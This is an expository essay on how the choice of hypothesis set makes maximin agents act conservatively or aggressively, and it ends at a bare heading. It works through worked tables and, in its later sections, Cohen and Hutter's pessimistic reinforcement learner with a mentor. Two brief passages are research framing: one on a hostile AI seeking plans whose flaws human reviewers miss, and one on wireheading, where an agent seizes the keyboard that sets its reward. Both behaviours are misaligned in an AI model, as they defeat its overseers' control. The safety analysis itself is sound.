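# How the hypothesis set decides whether maximin agents act conservatively or aggressively

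## Choosing by the worst case, and the set of hypotheses it needs

Under maximin, a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, an agent chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. Statisticians and economists developed the main versions in the twentieth century. Moral philosophers took up the rule in debates about justice and the environment, and AI researchers have since considered it for agents that must act in a world they only partly understand. Every version needs a list of ways the world might be, because "the worst result" means the worst across that list. Changing the list can therefore change the agent's choice, sometimes from leaving things alone to intervening drastically.

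In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) argued against the philosopher John Rawls, who had built a theory of justice on maximin. Harsanyi described a New Yorker with two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago, but taking it means boarding a plane at short notice, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. A maximin agent compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job in New York and death on the way to Chicago, so it stays in New York however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi thought this plainly irrational, and added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

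In his example, Harsanyi assumes in parentheses that the New Yorker has zero chance of dying soon from any other cause. If the New York apartment building might have a gas leak, staying put could also end in death, so comparing worst cases no longer obviously favours it, even though the flight hasn't changed.

To see what happens then, a few definitions help. An *option* is anything the agent can choose. A *hypothesis* is an account of the world detailed enough to give, for each option, the probability of each outcome. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and the *expected utility* of option $a$ under hypothesis $h$ is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities that $h$ gives them:

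$$EU_h(a)=\sum_o P_h(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

A *credence* is the probability the agent assigns to a hypothesis itself. An orthodox (Bayesian) agent uses its credences to average a second time, over hypotheses. A maximin agent replaces that second average with a minimum over its *hypothesis set* $H$, and takes the option with the highest score:

$$V(a)=\min_{h\in H}EU_h(a)$$

Harsanyi gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. The poor job is worth 10, the excellent one 100, and death −1,000,000. On the first hypothesis, the building is safe and one flight in a million crashes. On the second, the airline has neglected its maintenance and one flight in 5,000 crashes. On the third, the airline is sound, but a gas leak gives anyone who stays in the building a one-in-1,000 chance of dying.

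| Hypothesis | Stay in New York | Fly to Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| All in order | 10 | 99 |
| Neglected airline | 10 | −100 |
| Gas leak | −990 | 99 |

If the set contains only the first row, the agent flies. If the neglected airline is added, the agent stays, because the worst case is 10 for staying and −100 for flying. If the gas leak is also added, the agent flies again, because the worst case for staying is now −990.

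Credences did not affect this choice. An agent that gives the leak a one-in-a-billion chance chooses the same way as one that thinks it as likely as not, so long as both keep it in the set. Plausibility matters only for deciding whether a hypothesis belongs in the set. Over the first two rows, staying is a *constant act*, an option worth the same under every hypothesis in the set, and it looked safe because the set did not yet include a hypothesis under which staying fails.

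### The worst outcome and the worst distribution

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald considered an experimenter who knows only that the probability distribution producing the data belongs to some class $\Omega$. For each way of deciding, the experimenter works out the *risk*, the expected loss plus the expected cost of gathering data, under every distribution in $\Omega$. A minimax solution makes the largest of these risks as small as possible. With losses turned into utilities, this is the formula for $V(a)$ above. Probabilities still count within a hypothesis, and only the choice among hypotheses is pessimistic. Philosophers often attach Wald's name to maximin, but they usually state it as a rule about single outcomes, as Harsanyi did.

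Wald assumed that the experimenter already has $\Omega$ before the theory starts. In his examples that is reasonable. One concerns a buyer who must accept or reject a factory lot with an unknown proportion of defective units. Accepting is better below some threshold proportion and rejecting is better above it, and the loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance from the threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the losses are equally steep on both sides and the buyer inspects nothing, the minimax decision depends on which proportions are possible. If any proportion from 0 to 100 per cent is possible, the true proportion could be as much as 90 points above the threshold but only 10 below it, so a minimax buyer rejects the lot. If the buyer knows that no lot contains more than 15 per cent defectives, the true proportion could be at most 5 points above the threshold, and the same buyer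 accepts. The buyer may well be able to tell from the factory's records which range is right, but someone wondering about gas leaks and airlines has no comparable record of everything that might go wrong.

Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is the best choice for someone who averages over hypotheses using the least favourable *prior*. This is the distribution of credence under which the best available response does worst. Harsanyi made a rougher version of this point as a criticism. He argued that a maximin agent behaves as if the worst possibility had a probability of one or nearly one, and is responsible for that estimate even if it never states it. The least favourable prior depends on which hypotheses are in the class, so a new hypothesis can receive weight without any evidence for it.

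The version that economists now use comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1989. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A subject bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if correct. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in either urn, yet prefer a bet on urn A to a bet on urn B. No single probability fits that pattern, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies a chance of one half for each, which would make its bets as good as those on urn A.

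A set of probabilities does fit these choices. Suppose the subject allows for any share of black balls in urn B from 40 to 60 per cent. The worst-case expected winnings from a bet on either colour in urn B are then $40, while either bet on urn A is worth $50. Tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on in urn B raises the value back to $50, because the chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this preference for hedging into an axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. A second axiom, *certainty-independence*, requires that someone who prefers one option to another keep that preference when the same constant act is mixed into both in the same proportion.

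Together with standard requirements of consistency, continuity and monotonicity, these axioms are equivalent to choosing by the lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, its preferences fix that set uniquely. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with such preferences acts as if it had a set, and leaves open which set it ought to have. If the set contains one distribution, the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, the lowest expected utility is simply the utility of the worst single outcome, and the philosophers' maximin returns. (Infra-Bayesianism, a recent programme in the theory of AI agents, extends the same construction to learning.)

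An agent with a set of priors can use rules other than taking the minimum. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the maxmin rule with a stricter standard, on which one option beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. This standard does not rank the two options in the flight table, because staying is better on one row and flying is better on the other two. An agent that used only this standard would need another rule to choose between them, and keeping to the status quo is an obvious candidate. A maximin agent does not need another rule, because its scores rank every pair of options, apart from ties, without reference to what would happen if it did nothing.

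### Why anyone uses the rule

The first reason to choose by the worst case is that the agent may not know the probabilities. Wald thought a minimax solution was generally reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's subject likewise has too little information about urn B to settle on one probability. Inventing a precise one would make the decision more exact than the evidence supports.

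High stakes are another reason to choose by the worst case. Drawing on Rawls, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out four conditions under which maximin is a plausible guide, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises. Knowledge of the likelihoods must be impossible or very insecure. The decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes under consideration must also be realistic, which already restricts the hypothesis set. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an example. The conditions suit a choice in which only one option has a tolerable worst case. They are harder to meet when every option, including staying at home, leads to disaster under some hypothesis.

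Another reason to plan for the worst case is that an opponent may be looking for it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when researchers should assume that whatever can go wrong will, separates this reason from several that people confuse with it. If a hostile AI system is searching for a plan whose flaw its human reviewers will miss, the rarity of such plans doesn't protect the reviewers, because the search will find them. But if a training process sometimes produces a dangerous system by chance, what matters is how often that happens. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every line for a different reason, which is that a method that works against one also works when nobody is listening.

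That last argument holds only when the hypotheses can be ordered from easier to harder, so that preparing for the hardest also covers the others. The neglected airline and the gas leak can't be ordered this way, because guarding against the first means staying off the plane, while guarding against the second means leaving the building.

Harsanyi's main objection was that maximin makes behaviour depend wholly on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. He granted that maximin sometimes yields sensible decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. Rawls answered some of his other examples, such as a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients, by saying that maximin applies to large questions of social design, not small ones. Harsanyi replied that the scale of the examples was irrelevant, since a health service faces the same kind of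 choice when it divides scarce treatment among hundreds of thousands of patients.

The objection seems right against the single-outcome version. The expected-utility version avoids the simplest form of the objection, since an agent whose only hypothesis puts the crash rate at one in a million takes the plane. With the figures above, an agent would refuse only if some hypothesis in its set put the rate higher than about one in 11,000. But the same problem then arises with hypotheses instead of outcomes, because that one hypothesis can make the agent refuse however little credence the agent gives it.

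### What "conservative" and "aggressive" mean

Writers on maximin regularly call its choices conservative or aggressive, in three senses. In the first, a conservative agent keeps to the *default option*, which is whatever happens if it does not intervene. This may be inaction, the status quo or handing the decision to someone else. An aggressive agent intervenes, and the intervention is drastic if its results vary widely across hypotheses. In the second sense, often used in work on AI agents, a conservative agent avoids what has never been done before. In the third, commonly used by economists who study policy under uncertainty, the words describe how strongly an agent responds. For example, a conservative central bank changes interest rates less in response to a rise in inflation than it would if it were sure of its model.

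The default action, the smaller response and the one with precedent are not always the same, as a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows. A lake seems to be dying, and its managers can add iron acetate or do nothing. Doing nothing is the default. If an automatic pump will deliver a full dose tomorrow unless someone stops it, however, the full dose is the default, and halving it is an intervention that makes the response smaller. If the managers have treated many lakes with full doses and none with half, the smaller response is also the one without precedent. And if no lake in the region has ever died, leaving this one untreated could bring about something new.

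Hansson's figures, with no pump, also show why it is hard to call either choice the cautious one. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm that iron acetate does to animals drinking the water as −5. On one scientific opinion, only the treatment can save the lake. On another the lake recovers by itself, and on a third it dies whatever anyone does. Treating the lake therefore scores −5, −5 and −17, and doing nothing scores −12, 0 and −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, which Hansson regards as the precautionary choice because treatment could lead to the worse result. Without the third opinion, though, the worst case is −5 for treatment and −12 for doing nothing, so a maximin manager treats the lake. Treatment is a precaution against the lake's death and doing nothing is a precaution against poisoning the animals, which fits the philosopher Sandin's argument that an action is precautionary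 only with respect to something, and that people should state what.

The definition of $V(a)$ does not include a default option. Doing nothing is one more option with its own worst case, and a maximin agent keeps to it only if no alternative has a better worst case. Even so, people widely expect maximin to produce caution in the first sense. Harsanyi's follower of the rule avoids planes, bridges and marriage. Writers on environmental policy adopted maximin early as a formal version of the precautionary principle, the idea behind "better safe than sorry".

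## When one added hypothesis reverses the choice

An invented example shows how often a maximin agent can change its choice. Six isolated islands grow fruit, and a pest has reached all of them. The growers' council can release a wasp that preys on the pest, or it can leave the orchards alone, which is the default. Nobody has studied either insect on the islands, so the council lists hypotheses without assigning them probabilities and chooses by maximin.

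The council starts with one hypothesis, Normal, in which the pest is a nuisance and the wasp would reduce it a little. Then an ecologist proposes Backfire, in which the wasp also kills the bees that pollinate the trees. A farmer suggests Unchecked threat, in which the pest is about to multiply and will destroy the harvest unless the wasp contains it. Finally, a plant pathologist raises Disastrous intervention, in which the wasp carries a blight that kills the trees. The table gives the value of each option per island, followed by its worst case over the hypotheses listed so far.

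| Hypothesis added | Inaction | Intervention | Worst case so far, inaction | Worst case so far, intervention | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | Intervene |
| Backfire | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 | Wait |
| Unchecked threat | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Intervene |
| Disastrous intervention | 50 | −20 | 0 | −20 | Wait |

Each addition reverses the choice, although the council learns nothing about how likely any hypothesis is. Its final choice depends only on which hypotheses are in the set, but the number of reversals depends on the order in which they are added. If the farmer had spoken before the ecologist, the council would have favoured the wasp at the first three stages and changed its mind only at the last.

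### The exact condition

Adding a hypothesis can lower an option's worst case or leave it where it was. It can never raise it, because the minimum of a longer list is never higher than the minimum of a shorter one. Call the default $d$, the intervention $a$ and the new hypothesis $n$. Suppose that the agent currently chooses the default, so that $V(d)\ge V(a)$, and that it keeps to the default in a tie. Adding $n$ makes it switch to the intervention exactly when

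$$EU_n(d)<\min\{V(a),\,EU_n(a)\}$$

In other words, inaction must do worse under the new hypothesis than the intervention does under every hypothesis, old and new.

The right-hand side is the intervention's new score, and the default's new score is the smaller of $V(d)$ and $EU_n(d)$. Since $V(d)$ was at least as high as $V(a)$, it can't be below the intervention's new score, so the agent switches exactly when $EU_n(d)$ is. Apart from ties, the agent switches back to the default under the same condition with the two options swapped.

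Unchecked threat meets the condition because 0 is lower than both 10 and 20. How much good the intervention does under the new hypothesis hardly matters. If the farmer's hypothesis had put inaction at 15 and the wasp at 90, the wasp would be better by 75 points, but the council would still wait because 15 is more than the 10 that the wasp yields under Backfire. If the values were 9 and 11, the wasp would be better by only 2 points, but the council would release it.

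The same is true of the New Yorker's flight to Chicago, where the gas leak made staying home worse than flying with the neglected airline. If the leak carried only a one-in-20,000 chance of death, staying would be worth about −40, against −100 for the flight, and the New Yorker would stay home even though flying is much better if the leak exists. The chance of death must exceed about one in 9,000 to change the choice.

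A hypothesis under which the default turns out badly also doesn't favour the intervention if the intervention does no better. Suppose the pest will destroy the harvest whatever the council does, and the wasp will also kill the bees. Adding that hypothesis can't lead the council to choose the wasp, but it may lead the council to reject it. In Hansson's lake example, the opinion that the lake dies in any case had that effect.

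With two options, each reversal requires a result worse than any already in the table, because the lowest figure belongs to the option the agent has just rejected, and the agent returns to that option only if a new hypothesis gives its current choice an even lower result. On the islands, the successive lows are 10, 0 and −20. If utility has a *reward floor*, a lowest value that any hypothesis can assign to any outcome, then, ties aside, the reversals must stop once an option's worst case reaches the floor. With three or more options, the agent leaves its current choice when the condition holds against at least one rival, and the new result need not be the lowest in the table.

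### A default that new hypotheses cannot dislodge

Suppose a maximin agent chooses the default under its current hypothesis set. Adding hypotheses can lower an option's worst case but never raise it. So if the new hypotheses don't lower the default's worst case, no other option can score higher than the default, however many hypotheses the agent adds. This condition always holds when the default is a constant act, meaning it has the same value under every hypothesis in the enlarged set.

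Inaction on the islands was worth 50 under both Normal and Backfire. Adding more hypotheses like Disastrous intervention would never have led the council to release the wasp, because they don't change the value of inaction. Adding Unchecked threat removed the guarantee of 50, because inaction is worth 0 under that hypothesis.

In economics, this guarantee is part of a definition of aversion to ambiguity, which here means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Ambiguity Made Precise* (Ghirardato and Marinacci, 1997 working paper; journal article 2002) compares agents who value outcomes in the same way. Under its definition, one agent is more averse to ambiguity than another if it keeps every preference the other has for a constant act over some other option. Ghirardato and Marinacci proved that one maxmin agent is more averse than another exactly when its set of probabilities contains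 the other's. So enlarging the set preserves every preference for a constant act.

Ghirardato and Marinacci built the comparison on constant acts because they thought these were the only acts everyone would regard as unambiguous in every problem. Their definition therefore doesn't settle how the ranking of two options changes when the results of both vary. Suppose a buyer offers the council a fixed 30 per island for its orchards. Over Normal and Backfire, the council ranks inaction first at 50, then the sale at 30 and the wasp at 10. Adding Unchecked threat lowers inaction to 0 and leaves the other two values unchanged. The council still prefers the sale to the wasp, as the theorem requires, but it now prefers both to inaction. It has become more averse to ambiguity in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense, and it will release the wasp if the buyer withdraws.

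*Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) interprets the larger set differently. It separates the ambiguity an agent perceives, which the set represents, from the agent's reaction to it. On this account, all maxmin agents react with the same extreme aversion, so the council now perceives more ambiguity but is no more pessimistic about it. This seems to describe the islands better, because the decision rule stayed the same and only the list grew.

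The same paper distinguishes constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state of the world, from *crisp* acts, which have the same expected utility under every probability distribution in the set. A bet on Ellsberg's urn A, whose contents are known, is crisp even though the bettor may win or lose. A crisp default supports the guarantee as well as a constant one does, as long as it stays crisp. The sale is worth 30 under any hypothesis that might be added. Inaction was crisp over Normal and Backfire only because the set did not yet include a hypothesis in which the pest multiplies.

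Under the stricter standard of *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which Ghirardato and colleagues call unambiguous preference, adding hypotheses can remove a preference but never create one. The council unambiguously prefers the wasp while Normal is its only hypothesis, loses that preference when Backfire is added, and never gains another. The choice reverses repeatedly under maximin because maximin ranks the options even when the hypotheses disagree.

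### How an expected-utility agent would respond

Now give the same problem to an expected-utility agent with credences of 0.7 in Normal and 0.3 in Backfire. Inaction is worth 50 and the wasp is worth $0.7\times 60+0.3\times 10=45$, so this agent waits, as the maximin council does. Suppose that it then gives Unchecked threat a credence of $p$ and scales down the other two in proportion. It releases the wasp only if

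$$45(1-p)+20p>50(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 0.2. At a credence of 1 per cent it goes on waiting, whereas the maximin council releases the wasp at any credence.

Adding Disastrous intervention could reverse the expected-utility agent's choice again. If the agent gives Unchecked threat a credence of 0.3, it prefers the wasp by 2.5 points. A credence of about 0.035 in Disastrous intervention is then enough to make it wait, because the wasp is 70 points worse than inaction under that hypothesis.

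An unlikely disaster can still change the choice of an agent that averages. If Unchecked threat made inaction worth −10,000, with releasing the wasp still worth 20, the original agent would intervene at a credence of about one in 2,000. The worse the disaster, the smaller the credence needed. The maximin council releases the wasp whether the value of inaction is −10,000 or 9, because both are below 10.

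### Releasing the wasp on five islands out of six

The council has so far treated all the islands alike. If it can release the wasp on some and not on others, and cares about the average result, it can hedge. Let $q$ be the share of islands that get the wasp. Over the first three hypotheses, the average is $50-40q$ under Backfire and $20q$ under Unchecked threat, and Normal is always better than at least one of these. Raising $q$ makes the first figure fall and the second rise, so the worse of the two is highest where they meet:

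$$50-40q=20q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac56$$

Releasing the wasp on five islands guarantees an average of 16.7, compared with 10 for releasing it everywhere and 0 for releasing it nowhere. This requires the islands to be isolated enough that neither the wasp nor the pest spreads between them. A council that has to treat the islands alike can guarantee the same expected value by rolling a die and releasing the wasp everywhere unless the die shows a six.

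Hedging makes the last reversal less extreme. The average under Disastrous intervention is $50-70q$, which equals $20q$ at $q=5/9$. A council that must choose all or nothing switches from releasing the wasp to doing nothing, while one that can mix only reduces the probability of release from 5/6 to 5/9, which guarantees an average of 11.1.

Hedging also makes it easier to move an agent away from inaction. The hypothesis that put inaction at 15 and the wasp at 90 didn't move the all-or-nothing council, because the wasp was worth only 10 under Backfire. A council that can mix releases the wasp with a probability of about 0.3, which guarantees an expected value of 37.8. When the probability of intervening is small enough, the worst case is still the hypothesis under which inaction does worst, so intervening helps if it does better than inaction under that hypothesis. A new hypothesis therefore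 moves a mixing agent away from complete inaction if inaction does worse under it than under any old hypothesis, and the intervention does better there than inaction.

The guarantee for a constant default still holds when actions can be mixed, because the proof covers mixtures as well as single actions. Ghirardato and colleagues define a crisp act as one that can't be used to hedge another. Over Normal and Backfire, mixing the wasp with inaction gives a worst case of $50-40q$, which is the weighted average of the two worst cases, so the council gains nothing by mixing.

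Rolling a die has two problems that dividing the islands doesn't. First, the council may not want to accept the result. If the die shows a three, the council is due to release the wasp everywhere, with a worst case of 10, and rolling again looks better at 16.7. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe this difficulty for bets on Ellsberg's urns. Someone averse to ambiguity who can't commit to a coin toss will want to toss again, possibly without end. Second, the figure of 16.7 assumes that the same hypothesis holds whatever the die shows. If an opponent could choose the hypothesis after seeing the roll, the council would get 10 five times in six and 0 otherwise, an average of 8.3, which is less than the 10 it could secure by releasing the wasp everywhere without rolling.

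Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people want such a hedge. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow, as Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961, gives a chance of winning one percentage point higher than betting on white. In some sessions the experimenters offered to have a third party toss the coin after the draw, which removed concerns about both commitment and timing. Even so, 37 per cent of participants bet on white, compared with 23 per cent of those who first watched two short videos, one explaining the toss from the side of the urn and the other from the side of the coin. Where participants could only imagine a coin, 45 per cent bet on white without the videos and 58 per cent after them. The groups had only 54 to 60 people each, so the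 changes within each setting are uncertain. The gap between the two groups that watched the videos, 23 against 58 per cent, is much clearer, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that some people want to hedge but don't trust a toss they would have to carry out in their heads.

When mixing is allowed, Wald's least favourable prior for the first three hypotheses gives a credence of 2/3 to Unchecked threat, 1/3 to Backfire and 0 to Normal. Adding Disastrous intervention, which receives 2/9, raises Unchecked threat to 7/9 and lowers Backfire to 0, while Normal stays at 0. The expected-utility agent, by contrast, scaled down its credences in the old hypotheses by the same factor when it added a new one.

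### Which hypotheses can make a difference

Backfire no longer affects the choice because Disastrous intervention is worse for the wasp and no better for inaction. Adding a blend of hypotheses already in the set never affects the choice. Suppose the chair of the council proposes an even blend of Backfire and Unchecked threat to reconcile the ecologist and the farmer. Under the blend, inaction is worth 25 and the wasp 15. The average of two numbers is never below the lower one, so neither option's worst case falls and the council's choice stays the same. This is true for any weights, and for mixtures of options too.

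It also explains why the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem can be convex, meaning it contains every blend of its members. Blends don't change any score, because scores depend only on the set's extreme points, the hypotheses that are not blends of others. The chair and most experts may think the compromise far more plausible than either of the hypotheses it combines, but adding it won't change a maximin council's choice. Someone who wants to change that choice has to propose a hypothesis that isn't a blend of those already in the set, and with enough freedom to do so could make almost any policy come out best.

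A hypothesis can be extreme in this sense without containing any unusual probabilities. Ghirardato and Marinacci give an example with three states of the world. Distribution P gives the first and third states a probability of one half each, Q makes the second state certain, and R gives one half each to the first and second. For every event, R's probability lies within the range set by P and Q, so adding R leaves the worst-case value of every simple win-or-lose bet unchanged, and testing an agent only on such bets would not reveal the addition. But R is not a weighted average of P and Q, so it can lower the worst-case value of other options. An option that pays 0, 1 and 2 in the three states is worth 1 under both P and Q, but only 0.5 under R. A maximin agent choosing between this option and a sure 0.75 picks the option before R is added and the sure 0.75 afterwards.

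## The view that pessimism makes an agent conservative

An agent can't rule out that an action it has never tried will end in disaster. If its hypothesis set includes a disaster for every untried action, maximin should keep the agent to what it already knows. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) modeled such an agent mathematically and proved a version of this idea, which they summed up as "pessimists respect precedent". Conservative here means avoiding what has never happened before, which isn't always the same as leaving things alone.

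Designers might want such an agent because they can't list every bad outcome and forbid it. In a simple setting, they could have the agent watch a trusted person and copy only what that person did in the same situation. But in a complex world the same situation rarely recurs, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. Some methods for planning against the worst case start from a model that is roughly right everywhere, with a margin for error. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent could learn such a model only by experiencing the failures it is supposed to avoid.

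### How the agent chooses

The agent is a *reinforcement learner*. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which give the probability of every observation and reward after any history of interaction. The agent starts with some credence in each world-model and updates by Bayes' rule. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is one of them.

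Before each action, the agent ranks the world-models by their current credence. It takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of the total, and these become its hypothesis set, written $M_t^\beta$ at step $t$. It then looks for the policy $\pi$, a plan for what to do after any history, that achieves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward from now on if world-model $\nu$ is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the usual maximin rule with policies as the options, except that the agent builds its own set of hypotheses from its credences and rebuilds it at every step as evidence comes in.

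Suppose an agent running a greenhouse can either water the plants as usual or open a valve that nobody has opened before.

| World-model | Credence | Water as usual | Open the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better irrigation | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Slight improvement | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Leak | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ruin | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

If $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent needs only the first two rows, which have a total probability of 0.85. The worst case is 0.6 for watering and 0.7 for opening the valve, so the agent opens the valve. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the set also includes the leak. The worst case is then 0.5 for watering and 0.2 for opening the valve, so the agent waters as usual. If $\beta$ is 0.96, the set includes all four rows, and the worst case for opening the valve falls to zero. An agent that maximised expected value would open the valve, which has an expected value of 0.735, compared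 with 0.59 for watering.

A maximin agent can't learn that the valve is harmless if it never opens it. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions in the agent's place. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to its credences, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the agent's worst case is 0.5, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, there is a 15 per cent chance that the mentor chooses. The agent also defers to the mentor whenever every policy has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward.

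The agent judges its own plans by their worst case across its hypotheses, but it judges the mentor by one hypothesis drawn at random. A hypothesis under which the mentor causes a disaster therefore doesn't rule out handing control to the mentor, though doing so may still be unsafe.

### Why it respects precedent

An *event* is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "someone has just opened the valve". Let $\mu$ be the true world, and suppose that the event $E$ has never happened. The agent's world-models include $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. This model is a catastrophe-from-action hypothesis for the event $E$.

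Until $E$ happens, the copy and the true world give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the agent's credences in the two by the same factor at every step, so the ratio between them, $c_E$, stays constant until $E$ happens, however long that takes.

Suppose the copy is in the hypothesis set and the agent considers an action that would make $E$ happen. Under the copy, this action is worth zero, so its worst case is zero. If another policy has a worst case above zero, the agent prefers that policy. Otherwise, it hands over to the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't cause $E$ itself. It may follow a plan that leads towards $E$, because rewards continue under the copy until $E$ happens, but it reconsiders at every step and won't take the action that would cause $E$.

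On the islands, the hypothesis Unchecked threat led the council to release the wasp because inaction scored lower under that hypothesis than releasing the wasp did under any hypothesis. No hypothesis can have that effect here, because the unprecedented action already scores zero, the lowest possible reward, and the default can't score less. At worst, an added hypothesis lowers the default's score to zero, which makes a tie, and the mentor then chooses.

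All this depends on the copy staying in the set. It is certain to be there as long as its credence exceeds $1-\beta$, because the world-models left out have less than $1-\beta$ between them. The copy's credence can fall below that level only if credence in the true world falls in proportion, and Bayesian updating seldom reduces credence in the truth by much. The probability that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred, and the same holds for any other fraction. (This is an application of Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result in probability theory.)

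Together, these steps give the theorem. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$, over its whole lifetime, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The numerator, $1-\beta$, is the share of credence that the agent may ignore. In the denominator, $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial credence in the true world, and $c_E$ is its initial credence in the copy as a fraction of $w(\mu)$, so their product is its initial credence in the copy. The guarantee is strong when the agent ignores far less credence than it gives to the copy.

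Suppose the agent initially gives the true world a credence of one in 100 and the copy a credence 10,000 times smaller, or one in a million. To keep the probability of causing $E$ below 1 per cent, the agent must ignore less than one part in 100 million, so $\beta$ must be above 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that designers can improve on this by letting the mentor act alone before the agent starts. If that experience raised the credence in the true world to one half, the agent could ignore fifty times as much.

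The proof also requires that the copy be one of the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory. This includes the copy as long as checking for $E$ takes little enough extra computation. Designers need to know only roughly how much computation it would take to detect the bad event, and don't have to define it or recognise it when it happens. But they have to choose $\beta$ with the event in mind. No value below 1 protects against every event, because fewer than $1/(1-\beta)$ world-models can each have a credence above $1-\beta$, and the guarantee doesn't cover events whose copies start with too little credence.

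One such event is the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. If a computer can check for this with little enough computation, then as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero. This holds even if nobody has told the agent why the mentor avoids the action.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of whatever determines its reward. Suppose operators enter the agent's reward on a keyboard. Under one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, so the best policy may be to take over the keyboard. Under another, the reward is how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the evidence so far, and an ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to attempt the takeover because doing so would reveal which is right. A pessimistic agent with both world-models in its set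 values the takeover no more highly than the second one does, and that value is presumably low. This probably requires much less pessimism than the theorem does, because the agent could give substantial credence to both world-models. Cohen and Hutter offered the argument only as motivation, and added that people should demand more rigour of reassuring arguments than of worrying ones.

### What the agent can still achieve

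Cohen and Hutter proved that even an agent this wary of novelty eventually does at least as well as its mentor while hardly ever asking for help. With probability 1, any shortfall in the value of its policy compared with the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the probability that it hands over to the mentor.

The main reason is that any world-model that keeps a lasting share of the agent's credence must eventually predict the results of the agent's actual actions correctly. For familiar behaviour, the worst case over the set therefore approaches the true value. If the mentor kept doing better, the agent would keep handing over often enough to see the mentor's results and learn to match them. The copies with disastrous endings don't prevent this, because they differ from the true world only after events that haven't happened. The proof needs real rewards to stay above some positive minimum,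 because otherwise the agent might keep triggering the rule that it hands over when every worst case is zero.

These results describe only what happens in the limit. Cohen and Hutter gave no bound on how long the agent needs, and explained that the usual guarantee on total losses is impossible in a fully general environment, where a single mistake may be irreversible.

They had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approached 1, and found a simple example in which it doesn't. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 on average. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1. An observer weighing the hypothesis of a fair coin against that of a coin slightly biased towards heads will therefore become 99 per cent certain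 that the choices aren't fair. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever reaching that level of certainty.

The precedent theorem does not prevent the observer from becoming 99 per cent certain, even though that event is unprecedented, because the theorem limits only what the agent is the first to cause. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, a flip by the mentor probably completes the event after the agent's earlier choices have brought it within reach. This is harmless with coins. In a more dangerous setting, the mentor would have to avoid causing a catastrophe both when acting alone and when acting in situations that the agent has created.

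In the example, the agent has an advantage over a system that simply imitates the mentor, because it notices that heads pays more, while an imitator would go on choosing tails half the time. For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter had only an informal argument that the agent would do better. They hesitantly suggested that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what they have seen, so an agent that is 99 per cent pessimistic could exploit such patterns and outperform its human mentor. That argument is plausible for $\beta=0.99$, but the guarantee against an event whose copy has a credence of one in a million needs a $\beta$ much closer to 1, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

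### Golden Handcuffs

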